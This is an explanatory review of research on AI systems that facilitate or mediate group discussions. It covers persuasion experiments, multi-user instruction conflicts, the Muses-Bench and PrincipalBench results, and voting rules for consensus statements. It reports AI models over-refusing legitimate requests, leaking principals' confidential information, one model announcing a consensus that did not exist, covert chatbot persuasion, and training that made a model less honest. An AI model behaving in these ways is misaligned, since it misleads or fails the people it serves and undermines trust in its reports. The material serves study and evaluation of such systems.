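*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with skilled human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text chats. Elite debaters shifted people's agreement with a UK policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with an unrelated chat, and AI shifted it 4.6 points further. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes. In another experiment, AI increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did, again compared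 with an unrelated chat.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and started almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. This matters for facilitators that write more than all the members combined, although the ones in the charity experiments mostly wrote recaps and questions rather than arguments.

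Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Hidden persuasion had much less effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,160 Americans were given a general-purpose chatbot running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. After eight weeks, this had shifted support for a specific proposal of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that included zero. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against people's views shifted it by 21 points.

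One reason is that the hidden arguments rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. Even among those who did, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of that of the open conversation. Although the hidden arguments were usually brief asides, users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the unmodified version.

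A group meets to discuss the decision, so a biased facilitator would not have to wait for the subject to come up. It could also influence several votes with one message. But group members can challenge what it writes and argue with each other, while in these one-to-one chats nobody else was present to do so. A facilitator's effect in a group could therefore be smaller than the 1-point result or larger than the 21-point result.

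## Taking instructions from several people at once

The chatbots in the persuasion experiments each followed one set of instructions. An assistant in a meeting can get instructions from every member and from whoever set it up, and these people may want different things. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that current models handle this badly because developers build them to serve one person at a time.

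### One user role and one score

A chat model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled with a role. The developer's instructions have one role, the model's replies have another, and whatever people type is labelled "user". If four colleagues share a chat, the software has to write their names into the text, as in "Chair: keep the recap short. Junior: include my objection." The model can read the names, but the format doesn't mark the colleagues as separate people with separate rights.

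Training reinforces this. Developers first show the model example conversations, each with one good reply, and then use a reward model to score its replies. A standard reward model gives each reply a single score, while the Habermas Machine's reward model scores a draft separately for each member. Developers can't tell from a single score that a recap pleased the chair but misrepresented the junior.

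### Three conflicts in one meeting

Suppose one of the three seniors in the promotion meeting chairs it and has set up the assistant to finish in 20 minutes with a recommendation. Another senior asks for a recap that covers only the arguments for their candidate. The junior then asks the assistant to include her objection that the candidate has never led a team.

Suppose a team member has told the assistant privately that she is applying for a job elsewhere. Later, a senior colleague asks it whether she seems committed to the team. Even a refusal to answer could give her away if it mentions that she has shared something in confidence.

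Suppose the chair of a meeting has told an AI assistant to push for a recommendation, but after 20 minutes everyone else wants to postpone the decision. The assistant can follow the chair's instruction or help the group plan another meeting. The chair may have a real deadline, or may just want to decide before anyone changes their mind.

### What OpenAI's rules imply

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave, including whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. The developer, often called an operator, is the customer who builds a product on the model. The October 2025 version says: "Models should obey developer instructions unless overridden by root or system instructions." Root and system are the two levels that OpenAI controls.

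An instruction no longer applies if it is "superseded by an instruction in a later message at the same level". This is sensible for one person, who may have changed their mind, but if four people share the user role, a literal reading gives priority to whoever wrote last. A junior member's request would replace a senior member's earlier one until the senior member repeated it.

Under the same rules, the model should resolve conflicts by considering the overall purpose of the conversation, and ask when the user's intent is unclear. A capable model might therefore write a recap with both sides' arguments. This would depend on how it judges the meeting's purpose, since the ranking itself does not require it to include the junior's arguments.

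The chair's power depends on where the software puts the setup instruction. The instruction outranks all the members together if it is in the developer's message, but is just one request among several if it is in the user's message. The members may not know which applies, because users often can't see the developer's message.

OpenAI gives developers wide freedom partly because it expects developers who restrict users too much to lose customers. This argument is weaker for meetings, because the junior employee can't switch to another assistant if her employer chose this one.

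Her job application is better protected, because the rules forbid the model from revealing private or sensitive information about people, although what counts as private depends partly on context. It is less clear whether the rules would protect a private doubt about the candidate, which is the kind of remark a mediator might have reason to raise with the group.

OpenAI updated these rules in December 2025 and August 2026. The changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* mainly concern teenagers, unsupported premises and clarity about what the model can do, rather than conversations between several users. In its group chats, which it has since begun to close, OpenAI let people set custom instructions for each chat, so one set of preferences could shape the replies everyone received.

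### A formula for several principals

A principal is a person whose instructions and interests an AI system is meant to serve. Yang and colleagues describe an assistant with several principals, each of whom has a utility, a number for how good an action is for that person. The assistant chooses the permitted action with the highest weighted total:

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Here U₁ is the first person's utility and w₁ is the weight given to it. Suppose a recap with the junior's objection is worth 0.6 to each of the three seniors and 1 to the junior, while a recap without it is worth 0.8 to each senior and 0 to the junior. If everyone has a weight of 1, including the objection scores higher, 2.8 to 2.4. If each senior has a weight of 2 and the junior still has a weight of 1, leaving it out scores higher, 4.8 to 4.6.

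The assistant may not fulfill a lower-ranking person's request at the expense of a conflicting request from someone higher-ranking, and it may not give private information to anyone who lacks permission to see it. The second rule would keep the junior's job application private no matter how much the seniors wanted to know about it.

The formula doesn't specify who should set the weights, which is the problem of choosing an aggregation rule. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the ranks and permissions in advance. Their experiments test whether models follow such rules, so they don't show whether a model can balance the wishes of four equals.

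### How 26 models scored

The researchers built Muses-Bench, a set of tests based on three tasks with simulated colleagues. In the task on conflicting instructions, a chief executive might order a project stopped while an engineer asks for help continuing it. The model must choose which requests to accept and then carry them out, including details such as a word limit.

In the privacy task, the model must protect confidential information, such as a salary database that a human resources director is allowed to see but an engineer is not. Some of the simulated users pressure the model or falsely claim to have permission. In the coordination task, the model must find a meeting time that suits all required attendees, even if some people share their availability only when asked.

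The table shows six of the 26 models, with scores out of 100.

| Model | Chose the right requests | Carried them out | Kept information private | Helped authorised users | Found a valid meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
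| GPT-4o-mini | 62.5 | 57.9 | 96.7 | 64.4 | 33.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

GLM-5.3 had the highest average, 90.5. The best models usually recognised whose request should take priority when the ranks were explicit. Coordination was harder, and even GLM-5.3 failed in a fifth of those cases. In one conversation, Llama 3 70B announced a consensus although a participant had said the time was unsuitable. A facilitator that did this in the promotion meeting would report agreement despite the junior's objection.

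Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when colleagues disagreed. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 86% to 62%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 94% to 87%. Some of the drop may have occurred because the requests in these cases were harder.

A further test on four models supports this for some of them. The researchers gave each model one person's request at a time, with no conflicting requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still scored only 67% on requests from the conflict cases, compared with 87% on the others, and most of GPT-5.2's gap also remained. But GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B improved on the conflict cases by 6 and 11 points, so disagreement seems to have lowered their scores.

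Privacy often weakened as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. The presence of other users had mixed effects. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 20 points over a conversation with several people but by 7 when it was alone with the person seeking the information. GPT-5.2 leaked information in 32% of conversations when alone with that person and in none when others were present. It also became much less helpful to authorised users when other users were in the conversation.

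Job titles affected one model even when they were irrelevant. In another test, the researchers gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior title and explained that authority depended on who owned the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by about 7 points, while the other three models' scores hardly changed. A junior employee running a project could therefore get worse service from that model than a senior employee running the same project.

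### Letting the organiser speak for everyone

Designers could avoid much of the difficulty by having the assistant deal only with the organiser. When Yang and colleagues tried this in the coordination task, the success rate rose by 15 to 32 percentage points in all four models. With all availability known from the start, GPT-5.2 found a valid time in 94% of cases, up from 63%. The participants' constraints were the same in both setups, so keeping track of several speakers seems to have been a large part of the problem.

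However, this organiser was a simulation that answered from everyone's calendars and had no preferences of its own. The chair of the promotion meeting might forget the junior's objection or prefer not to pass it on. The assistant's task would then be easier because it would no longer hear from her.

The exact success rates also depend on which model simulates the participants. Success fell by 3 to 28 points when GPT-4o-mini replaced DeepSeek in that role, and real colleagues may behave differently from both. Yang and colleagues don't recommend ranking people by seniority in practice. They want authority to come from explicit policies that people can check, and they want users to be able to contest the assistant's decisions.

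### Loyalty to one person among others

An assistant can also represent one person while talking to someone else. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tests this with PrincipalBench, a set of simulated conversations. Li works at Pine AI, which sells an assistant that handles phone disputes for customers.

In one example, a woman is selling her car for $15,000. She tells the assistant that she would accept $12,000, but not to reveal this or let the buyer know she is keen to sell. The benchmark covers six kinds of failure:

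| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Leaking | Telling the buyer that her minimum is $12,000 |
| Giving in | Accepting $11,500 because the buyer threatens to leave |
| Weakening her position | Hinting that she is keen to sell |
| Leaking in a document | Writing "willing to take $12k" in the advertisement |
| Exposing third parties | Naming the witnesses to an incident who expected confidentiality |
| Over-refusing | Refusing to summarise the seller's own notes for her |

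Li and Shi ran 36 scenarios with 13 models, each under three prompts. AI judges decided whether the assistant had harmed the person it represented, counting a refusal to help as harm. The table gives the average harm rate over five runs.

| Model | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.5% |
| Mistral Large | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.5% |
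| Claude Opus | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GLM-4.6 | 46.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 | 71.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 75.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash's lead is uncertain because its results varied widely between runs. The gap between the top nine models and the bottom three is much more certain, and it remained when the researchers wrote new scenarios.

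The last three models, including GPT-5, over-refused in 67% of conversations and leaked in 3%, whereas the first nine over-refused in 14% and leaked in 12%. These three would have ranked as the safest in a test that measured only leaks. Li and Shi did not test the same models on ordinary requests, so the three may be overcautious in general, not only when they represent someone. The results are also dated, since OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026.

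### The trade-off between leaking and refusing

Li and Shi tried to reduce the failures with a prompt that told the model to treat the other party as a stranger whose urgency and credentials could be negotiating tactics. The prompt made no clear difference to the nine better models as a group, and the three that refused most often tended to get worse.

The prompt also sometimes led the assistant to mistake the person it represented for the opponent. In tests designed to detect this error, it refused that person's legitimate requests 9 times out of 12. Labeling each message to show whom the assistant was talking to reduced the refusals to 3 out of 12. This supports the idea that some failures occur because the format does not identify the people in a conversation.

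Li and Shi also trained two small models, with 8 billion parameters each, to leak less and refuse less. Reducing leaks usually increased refusals, and vice versa, and no version did very well on both. They call this a structural limit, but the experiments don't establish that because they cover only a few training methods and small models.

The Muses-Bench privacy scores suggest that the trade-off can be much milder. GLM-5.3 scored less than 2 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on keeping information private, but more than 32 points above it on helping authorised users. However, that task has a clear list of who may see what, whereas a negotiator has to judge what each remark might reveal.

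Li and Shi also cite a report by Anthropic that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to hostile agents had contributed to dishonesty. Without that training, Opus 4.8 was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating. A mediator has to be honest with everyone, so training a model to bargain hard for one person could make it less suitable as a mediator.

### When to serve one person and when the group

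A model with a perfect score on PrincipalBench could still be a poor mediator. Suppose the chair privately tells the assistant that he would accept the junior's candidate if the others insisted. An assistant representing him would keep this secret and go on arguing for his first choice. An assistant serving the whole group would also keep the secret, but it would not argue his side and might privately encourage him to mention that he is flexible.

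The two also need to treat objections differently. Under Li and Shi's prompt, nothing the other party says overrides the model's instructions, which is reasonable when that party is a stranger trying to buy a car cheaply. In the promotion meeting, though, the junior's objection may be a good reason for the group to change its mind.

Loyalty to one person is appropriate when interests openly conflict and the other side knows whom the assistant represents. The junior could reasonably use such an assistant to negotiate her pay or to prepare her argument before the meeting. Such assistants can also contribute to a group decision if everyone has one, as on Habermolt, where a voting rule combines the assistants' rankings.

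An assistant should serve the whole group when everyone depends on the same recap, speaking queue or group statement. The organiser still needs some authority, such as setting the agenda and the time limit. Letting the organiser decide whose objections appear in the recap is harder to justify, because the other members would mistake a one-sided account for a neutral one. Even a time limit can favour one side if it ends the discussion before a quiet member has spoken. Members therefore need to know who gave the assistant its instructions and be able to challenge them.

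## Defining what an AI that serves a group should aim for

Telling an assistant to "serve the whole group" leaves open what it should do when members disagree. If most members love a draft statement that the rest hate, somebody has to decide whether it should win. An aggregation rule turns several people's preferences into one choice, and sensible rules can produce different winners from the same preferences.

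### One group and four statements

Suppose ten members rate four draft statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Six members give one set of ratings, and the other four give another.

| Statement | Each of the six | Each of the four | Total | Lowest rating | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1 | 46 | 1 | 117,649 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 42 | 3 | 1,265,625 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 44 | 4 | 2,560,000 |
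| D | 1 | 7 | 34 | 1 | 2,401 |

If u₁ to uₙ are the members' ratings of a statement, the last three columns are:

- total: u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ
- lowest rating: min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ)
- product: u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ

Statement A has the highest total rating. It also wins under majority voting, including the Schulze method, because six of the ten people prefer it to every other statement. Statement C has the highest minimum rating and the highest product of ratings.

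The classic argument for maximising the total is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. As *The Sign Estimator* (2025) summarises it, the theorem assumes that each person's choices between gambles follow the standard axioms of rational choice, as do the group's. It also assumes that the group treats its members alike and is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. Under these assumptions, the group must be maximising the sum of its members' utilities. But the theorem doesn't show that one person's 7 on a survey means as much as another's.

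The lowest-rating rule follows the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for whatever makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. It can disregard nearly everyone else's ratings. If nine people rate a statement 7 and one rates it 3, that statement scores lower under this rule than one that all ten rate 4. Multiplying the ratings together is a compromise between these two rules. A drop from 2 to 1 halves the product, while a drop from 7 to 6 reduces it by only a seventh.

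Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, tried all three rules in the forerunner of the Habermas Machine. They used a single formula with a setting α for how much the group dislikes inequality:

[(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

At α = 0 this is the average, which ranks statements in the same order as the total. It approaches the nth root of the product of the ratings as α approaches 1, and the lowest rating as α grows without limit. In the example, the winner changes from A to C when α reaches about 0.17, so a mild dislike of inequality is enough to reject the majority's favourite.

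In the experiment, however, the choice of rule did not reliably change members' average agreement or the agreement of the least satisfied member. The researchers point out that choosing statements for the highest average already raised the lowest rating. The 16 drafts may also have been too similar for the rule to matter. If a model writes only statements like C, every rule will pick something like C.

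The researchers secretly based some statements on only three or four of a group's five opinions. The members whose opinions were left out agreed with these statements 0.47 points less than the others did on a seven-point scale, although they rated the quality of the writing about the same.

In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) argue that choosing among finished drafts limits a group to the compromises a language model has already generated. In their method, a separate model represents each member and estimates how well each possible next word fits that person's view. The software then searches for the text that scores highest for the least satisfied member. Its statements scored higher on this measure than the Habermas Machine's. But the scores come from models of the members, so a model that misrepresents someone would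 distort the whole statement.

Blair and Larson also use the product rule to choose a lottery over statements, because a lottery can share out influence when no single text does. With the ratings in the example, the rule would select A about 22% of the time and C about 78%. No coalition could then do better with its proportional share of the probability. A group that needs one text to sign may still find it hard to accept a choice that depended on chance.

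### The proportional veto core

Choosing a statement by total rating or majority vote can override four members out of ten, while the lowest-rating rule can let one member override nine. In 1981, the economist Hervé Moulin proposed the proportional veto core, in which a coalition's power to block statements grows with its size.

A coalition can block a statement if all its members prefer enough of the other statements to it. If the coalition has t of the n members, and they all prefer s of the m statements to the one in question, they can block it when:

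s/m > 1 − t/n

The core consists of the statements that no coalition can block. In the example, the four members all prefer B, C and D to A. That is three of the four statements, or 0.75, which exceeds the threshold of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 for a coalition of four in ten. The four members can therefore block A, so A is not in the core.

| Statement | Coalition | Statements it prefers | Share | Threshold | Result |
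|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The four | B, C, D | 0.75 | 0.6 | Blocked |
| B | The four | C, D | 0.5 | 0.6 | Not blocked |
| B | The six | A | 0.25 | 0.4 | Not blocked |
| C | The six | A, B | 0.5 | 0.4 | Blocked |
| D | The six | A, B, C | 0.75 | 0.4 | Blocked |

Only B remains. In effect, the four can strike out one statement and the six can strike out two. Moulin showed that coalitions cannot in general have more power than this, because they could then veto every option.

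The core protects the minority from the worst outcome, but it can miss a better compromise. C does better than B on all three rating scores. If the group moved from B to C, each of the six would lose one point and each of the four would gain two. The core doesn't take this into account because it uses only rankings, which don't record how strongly people prefer one option to another.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case, in which nearly everyone approves of nearly every option, but the only option in the core is one that nobody approves of. The paper studies which options a society should consider acceptable, so its rules can accept any number of them. One of its changes is that people can't help block an option they approve of.

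If members approve of anything they rate 4 or higher, the six can no longer block C, and both B and C pass. Dong and colleagues also argue that an option some people disapprove of shouldn't pass when everyone approves of another. This rule would remove B and leave C, the only statement all ten members approve of.

Other versions adjust the balance between majority and minority. In Dong and colleagues' preferred rule, a minority's blocking power also depends on how many people approve of the option it wants to block. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) proposes a family of rules that range from the proportional veto core to a rule that gives the majority more power. None of this research can determine how much protection a group's minority should have.

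### Exaggerated ratings

Rules that use ratings give people a reason to exaggerate. Tessler and colleagues cite this as a weakness of the formulas in the 2022 system, which treat the strength of different people's preferences as comparable.

Suppose the four members report 6 for C instead of 5. C's total rises from 44 to 48 and overtakes A's 46, so the four get a statement they actually rate 5 instead of one they rate 1. They still rank the statements in the same order, so majority voting still picks A and the veto core still contains only B.

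The six could retaliate by rating C at 3, which would cut its total to 42 and give A the highest total again. The lowest-rating and product rules are even easier to manipulate here. If just one of the six rates C at 1 instead of 4, B wins under both rules, and that member prefers B to C.

People can also misreport their rankings. In this example, neither side could gain from doing so under the veto core, because the four can always block A and the six can always block C and D. In some other groups, members could gain by misreporting. Tessler and colleagues suggest that designers might assume, when choosing a rule, that some members will misreport their views.

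Rankings limit exaggeration, but they do so by discarding the information that shows C is a better compromise than B. Asking people which statements they approve of restores some of that information, but they can lie about their approval too. If the six falsely said they disapproved of C, they could block it again and get B.

### Unlimited possible statements

A language model can always write another statement, so a core based on four drafts leaves out better ones the model might have written. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) extends the veto core to an unlimited number of statements. It replaces the count of statements with a probability distribution, such as the distribution over everything a particular model might write in response to a particular prompt. A coalition can block a statement if its members prefer a large enough share of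 this distribution to that statement.

With unlimited statements, the core can be empty, because there may always be another statement that everyone likes slightly better. The researchers therefore add a tolerance, ε, to the blocking threshold:

share of the distribution that the coalition prefers > 1 − t/n + ε

A statement's distance from common ground is the smallest tolerance at which nobody can block it. In the example, if all four statements are equally likely, this distance is 0 for B, 0.10 for C, 0.15 for A (0.75 − 0.6) and 0.35 for D.

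To find a suitable statement, the software follows a simple procedure:

1. Draw a large number of statements from the distribution.
2. Pick a member at random and remove the statement that this person likes least.
3. Repeat the second step until one statement is left.

The sample has to be large because the software picks members at random. If it ran this procedure on just A, B, C and D, it would pick three members. If it picked two of the six and one of the four, which has a probability of about 43%, it would end with B. If it picked three of the six, it would end with A.

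The researchers prove that the procedure works with probability 1 − δ if the number of statements drawn is:

(8/ε²) × ln[(32/(ε²δ)) × ln(32/(ε²δ))]

For a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% risk of failure, this comes to about 10,800 statements and the same number of questions asking someone which statement they like least. If people can compare only two statements at a time, it could take about 58 million comparisons. These numbers don't depend on the size of the group, so a country would need no more statements or questions than a large committee. But halving the tolerance more than quadruples the number of statements, and the researchers prove that no method can avoid this kind of growth in the worst case.

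Recognising a good statement is harder than producing one. About 30 random drafts give a 95% chance that at least one meets the same tolerance. In practice, a model would have to predict most of the answers people would give, so the guarantee would depend on the accuracy of those predictions.

### Tests with simulated voters

Much smaller samples worked well in the researchers' tests. For each of six political topics, GPT-5 mini wrote 100 statements and ranked them from the viewpoints of 100 invented people. Each method for choosing a statement had access to only 20 of these people and 20 statements. The researchers then measured the tolerance the chosen statement needed among all 100 people.

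A veto rule similar to the procedure above needed an average tolerance of at most 0.0014 on every topic. The Schulze method needed between 0.003 and 0.011, which is still small, since a tolerance of 0.011 lets a coalition exceed its blocking threshold by only about one percentage point. Choosing the statement with the most first-place votes did worst, needing 0.087 on abortion.

Chooi and colleagues also asked GPT to write its own common-ground statement. The table shows the average tolerance needed on abortion, where lower is better.

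| Method | Mixed voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| GPT, given only the topic | 0.010 | 0.278 |
| GPT, given 20 statements | 0.006 | 0.231 |
| GPT, given the statements and 20 voters' rankings | 0.003 | 0.198 |
| GPT, given descriptions of 20 voters | 0.003 | 0.107 |
| Random choice of statement | 0.061 | 0.175 |

GPT did well with a politically mixed group, but with conservative voters it did worse than a random choice unless it had descriptions of them. The researchers had expected this, because developers train models to suit the general population. An AI mediator may therefore write a statement that the general public would agree on instead of one that the people in the meeting would.

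The voters were simulated, so real people might disagree more sharply or in different ways. The researchers also tested the voting rules on data from real elections and found the same order, from the veto rule to first-place votes, but voters in those elections were not choosing between written statements.

### Which statements count as neutral

The veto core depends heavily on the distribution of statements the designer chooses. In the example, all four statements were equally likely. If the model instead wrote versions of A half the time, the statements that the four people prefer to A would make up only 0.5 of the distribution, and the four could no longer block A. The six could now block B, because A's share of 0.5 exceeds their threshold of 0.4. A would be the only statement left in the core, although nobody's preferences had changed.

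Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution has to be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest using a base model, which has not had the training that turns it into an assistant and may be more politically moderate. Another option is to have the model write from the viewpoint of a randomly chosen member, which is how they produced the statements for their tests.

The second option can remove the minority's protection, even though it sounds fair. If the model wrote each member's favourite statement, 60% of the distribution would be A and 40% would be D, and only A would be in the core. The veto core protects the minority in this group only if the distribution includes enough statements that the minority prefers to the majority's favourite.

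The choice also determines how the rule treats near copies. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and a text insulting a minority 1% of the time. Under the Schulze method, the insulting text can win if a slight majority prefers it, because the method gives 99 interchangeable summaries no more weight than one. Under their version of the veto core, even a small minority can block the insulting text, because its members prefer almost everything else the model writes.

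### A set of statements instead of one

A group that doesn't need a single position can avoid some of these conflicts by publishing a set of statements that each represent an equal share of the members. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) defines when such a set is fair. If there are k statements, any coalition with at least 1/k of the members is large enough to deserve one. The set is unfair if everyone in such a coalition would rate the same alternative statement at or above a certain level, but rates their assigned statement below that level.

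Their procedure looks for a statement that a large enough set of people all rate highly, assigns those people to it, and repeats this with everyone else. With two statements for the ten members, each has to represent five people. The procedure first assigns A to five of the six. The sixth then joins the four, and those five get C, because its lowest rating among them is higher than any other statement's. With five statements, each represents two people, so three statements would express the view in A and two the view in D. Everyone would have a statement they rated 7, but none of the statements would be a compromise.

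In August 2024, for a later version of the paper, the researchers collected opinions on abortion from 100 US residents and used GPT-4o to produce five statements. Another 100 people rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each one to maximize the average rating. Of the 100 raters, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When GPT-4o wrote five statements from a single prompt, the figure was 78.

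This is a modest improvement over the single prompt. The matching also raises both figures, since people could usually be assigned to one of the statements they liked best. The ratings measure whether people recognised their own view, but not whether they could accept the other four statements.

Giving each view a statement of equal length can also mislead readers about how common each view is. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, imagine nine people who hold one opinion and one who holds the opposite. Two statements of equal length would represent everybody but suggest an even split. They therefore limit the total number of words and divide them in proportion to how many people hold each view, so the nine get nine tenths of the text. In a consultation, that could leave too little room for a rare but important objection.

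A set can also include options that aren't group members' own views, such as projects a city might fund. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) extends the veto core to this kind of choice, so that a minority can block some combinations of options it strongly dislikes.

### Aims for the discussion itself

All these rules are ways to judge the final text. A facilitator in a live meeting might not write one, and a group can reach a popular decision after a discussion in which half its members never had a chance to speak. According to Zaghouani, a recurring criticism of the Habermas Machine is that members' endorsement of a text is not enough, and that they must also be able to trace, contest and change how it represents them.

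Designers could therefore set aims for the process. Four of them follow from the problems that facilitators are meant to solve:

| Aim | A possible definition |
|---|---|
| Equal chance to speak | Anyone who wants a turn gets one, and waits about as long as everyone else |
| Private facts shared | Relevant facts that only some members know reach the whole group before it decides |
| Dissent recorded | Objections that members still hold at the end appear in the record, in words they accept |
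| No push towards an outcome | The mediator would act in the same way if the options had swapped places |

These aims can conflict. If one member of a hiring panel has read most of the references, she may need more time than the others to share what she knows. A facilitator that gives everyone equal time would cut her off, while one that keeps asking her for facts would make participation less equal. Giving everyone an equal chance to speak conflicts less with sharing facts than giving everyone equal time does, because the other members can choose to let her use some of their time.

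Sharing facts also affects the outcome, and it should. In a hidden profile, the purpose of drawing out facts is to move the group towards a different option, so "no push" can't mean that the mediator has no effect on the decision. The definition in the table lets a facilitator ask for missing facts about every candidate, but not look harder for facts about one of them. It would also rule out Scout's evidence about the San Francisco pitcher if Scout would not have searched as readily for evidence favouring Boston.

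Recording dissent can put the dissenter at risk. Junior members in the South Korean experiment felt less safe when an AI relayed their objections, and a written record lasts longer than a chat message. Letting members decide whether the record includes their objection protects them, but a senior colleague can then pressure them to leave it out.

A facilitator that aims for agreement has reason to neglect all four, because it can reach agreement faster by calling on people who already agree, avoiding awkward facts and treating an objection as settled. A team that has to carry out a decision together still needs some agreement, though some philosophers question it as a goal. A practical solution is to treat the process aims as minimum requirements. The mediator could try to bring members closer together only after everyone has had a chance to speak and the group has heard any remaining objections.

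Members may also want a mediator to do things that conflict with neutrality. In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), several students wanted future AI mediators to assess their options when the team had to settle a disagreement. Others wanted a mediator that would challenge the team, for example by playing an investor. One student thought an AI could do this "with relatively little baggage". But students questioned whether an AI would be neutral, and who would be accountable for its advice, since it bears no responsibility for the result.

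Groups can avoid some of this conflict by separating the roles. An AI that has openly argued for an option could leave the summary to another system or a person. The group could then recognise and challenge the AI's advice more easily, though the advice would still not be neutral.

At the scale of a whole country, limited time and money also force trade-offs between the aims. Tessler and colleagues discuss a conflict between participation, equality and deliberation described by James Fishkin, who invented Deliberative Polling. Elections include many people and count them equally but involve little deliberation. Small representative assemblies can deliberate on equal terms but leave out nearly everyone. Open online discussions can combine wide participation with deliberation, but organised interests may dominate them. AI could make it cheaper to run many small discussions at once, but that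 alone would not ensure that the combined result treated people equally.

### Who counts as a member

An aggregation rule can't determine whose preferences to include. If another person with the same ratings as the four joined the group in the example, A's total would rise to 47 and C's to 49, so C would win instead of A. If three such people joined, D would win under majority voting, and C would be the only statement in the veto core.

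Researchers often leave open what an AI that serves a group should aim for. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) reviewed 281 papers on matching AI behaviour to social values and norms, and found that they often did not clearly define whose values or norms they meant.

The four people in the chat are the obvious members of the group in the promotion meeting, but the new leader's team will live with the decision for longer. Tessler and colleagues similarly note that public policy can affect far more people than those who discuss it. Giving everyone affected a vote is not always practical, and it may be unfair because some are affected much more than others. A group could at least name the absent people its decision will affect and ask some of them for objections before it decides.

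### Who chooses the rule

Once members know the drafts, choosing a rule is almost the same as choosing a statement. The six would favour majority voting or the total, because both select A. The four would favour the lowest rating or the product, because both select C. If the group chose the rule by majority vote, the six would win again, and the minority would have no more protection than before.

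Members could instead agree on a rule before they see the drafts, when they are less likely to know which side they will be on. This works better for a group that makes many decisions, because someone in the majority today may be in the minority next month. It works less well where the same people always lose, because they have good reason to insist on a veto rule that the permanent majority has good reason to refuse.

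Often, nobody in the group chooses what the AI aims for. The company that trains the model influences which statements it writes, the designer picks the rule, and the organiser's instructions may change what counts as success. Revel and Pénigaud argue that designers should make such choices explicit so that people can judge whether they are legitimate and, where relevant, consent to them. Tessler and colleagues leave open who should train and run a mediator for public decisions.

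Members' consent to a rule means little if they don't understand how much it affects which statement wins. Software could show them the winner under several rules before they agree to one. If A won under all of them, the group would have little reason to argue about the method. In the example, members would see that A has the highest total, that C's lowest rating is higher than any other statement's lowest rating, and that B is the only statement no coalition can block. They could then discuss whether to accept one of these statements or ask for another draft.

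## Testing whether a mediator serves the group

Once a group has agreed on its mediator's goals, it needs evidence that the mediator meets them. Asking members isn't enough, because in the charity experiments people praised the facilitators for including everyone even though the facilitators hadn't made turns more equal. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* therefore recommends separately measuring what groups decide, how the discussion runs and what participants think of it.

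The table gives one test for each of the four process aims, and adds equal treatment and useful messages.

| Aim | Test | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No push towards an outcome | Compare groups with and without the mediator | A shift in what groups decide | Shifts in opposite directions that cancel out |
| Equal treatment | Exchange names, order or sides in the same discussion | Favouritism towards a person or an option | Faults that affect everyone alike |
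| Dissent recorded | Count majority and minority opinions separately | A summary that drops minority opinions more often | Opinions that nobody voiced |
| Equal chance to speak | Set records of speech beside surveys | A gap between measured and perceived equality | How much a member influenced the others |
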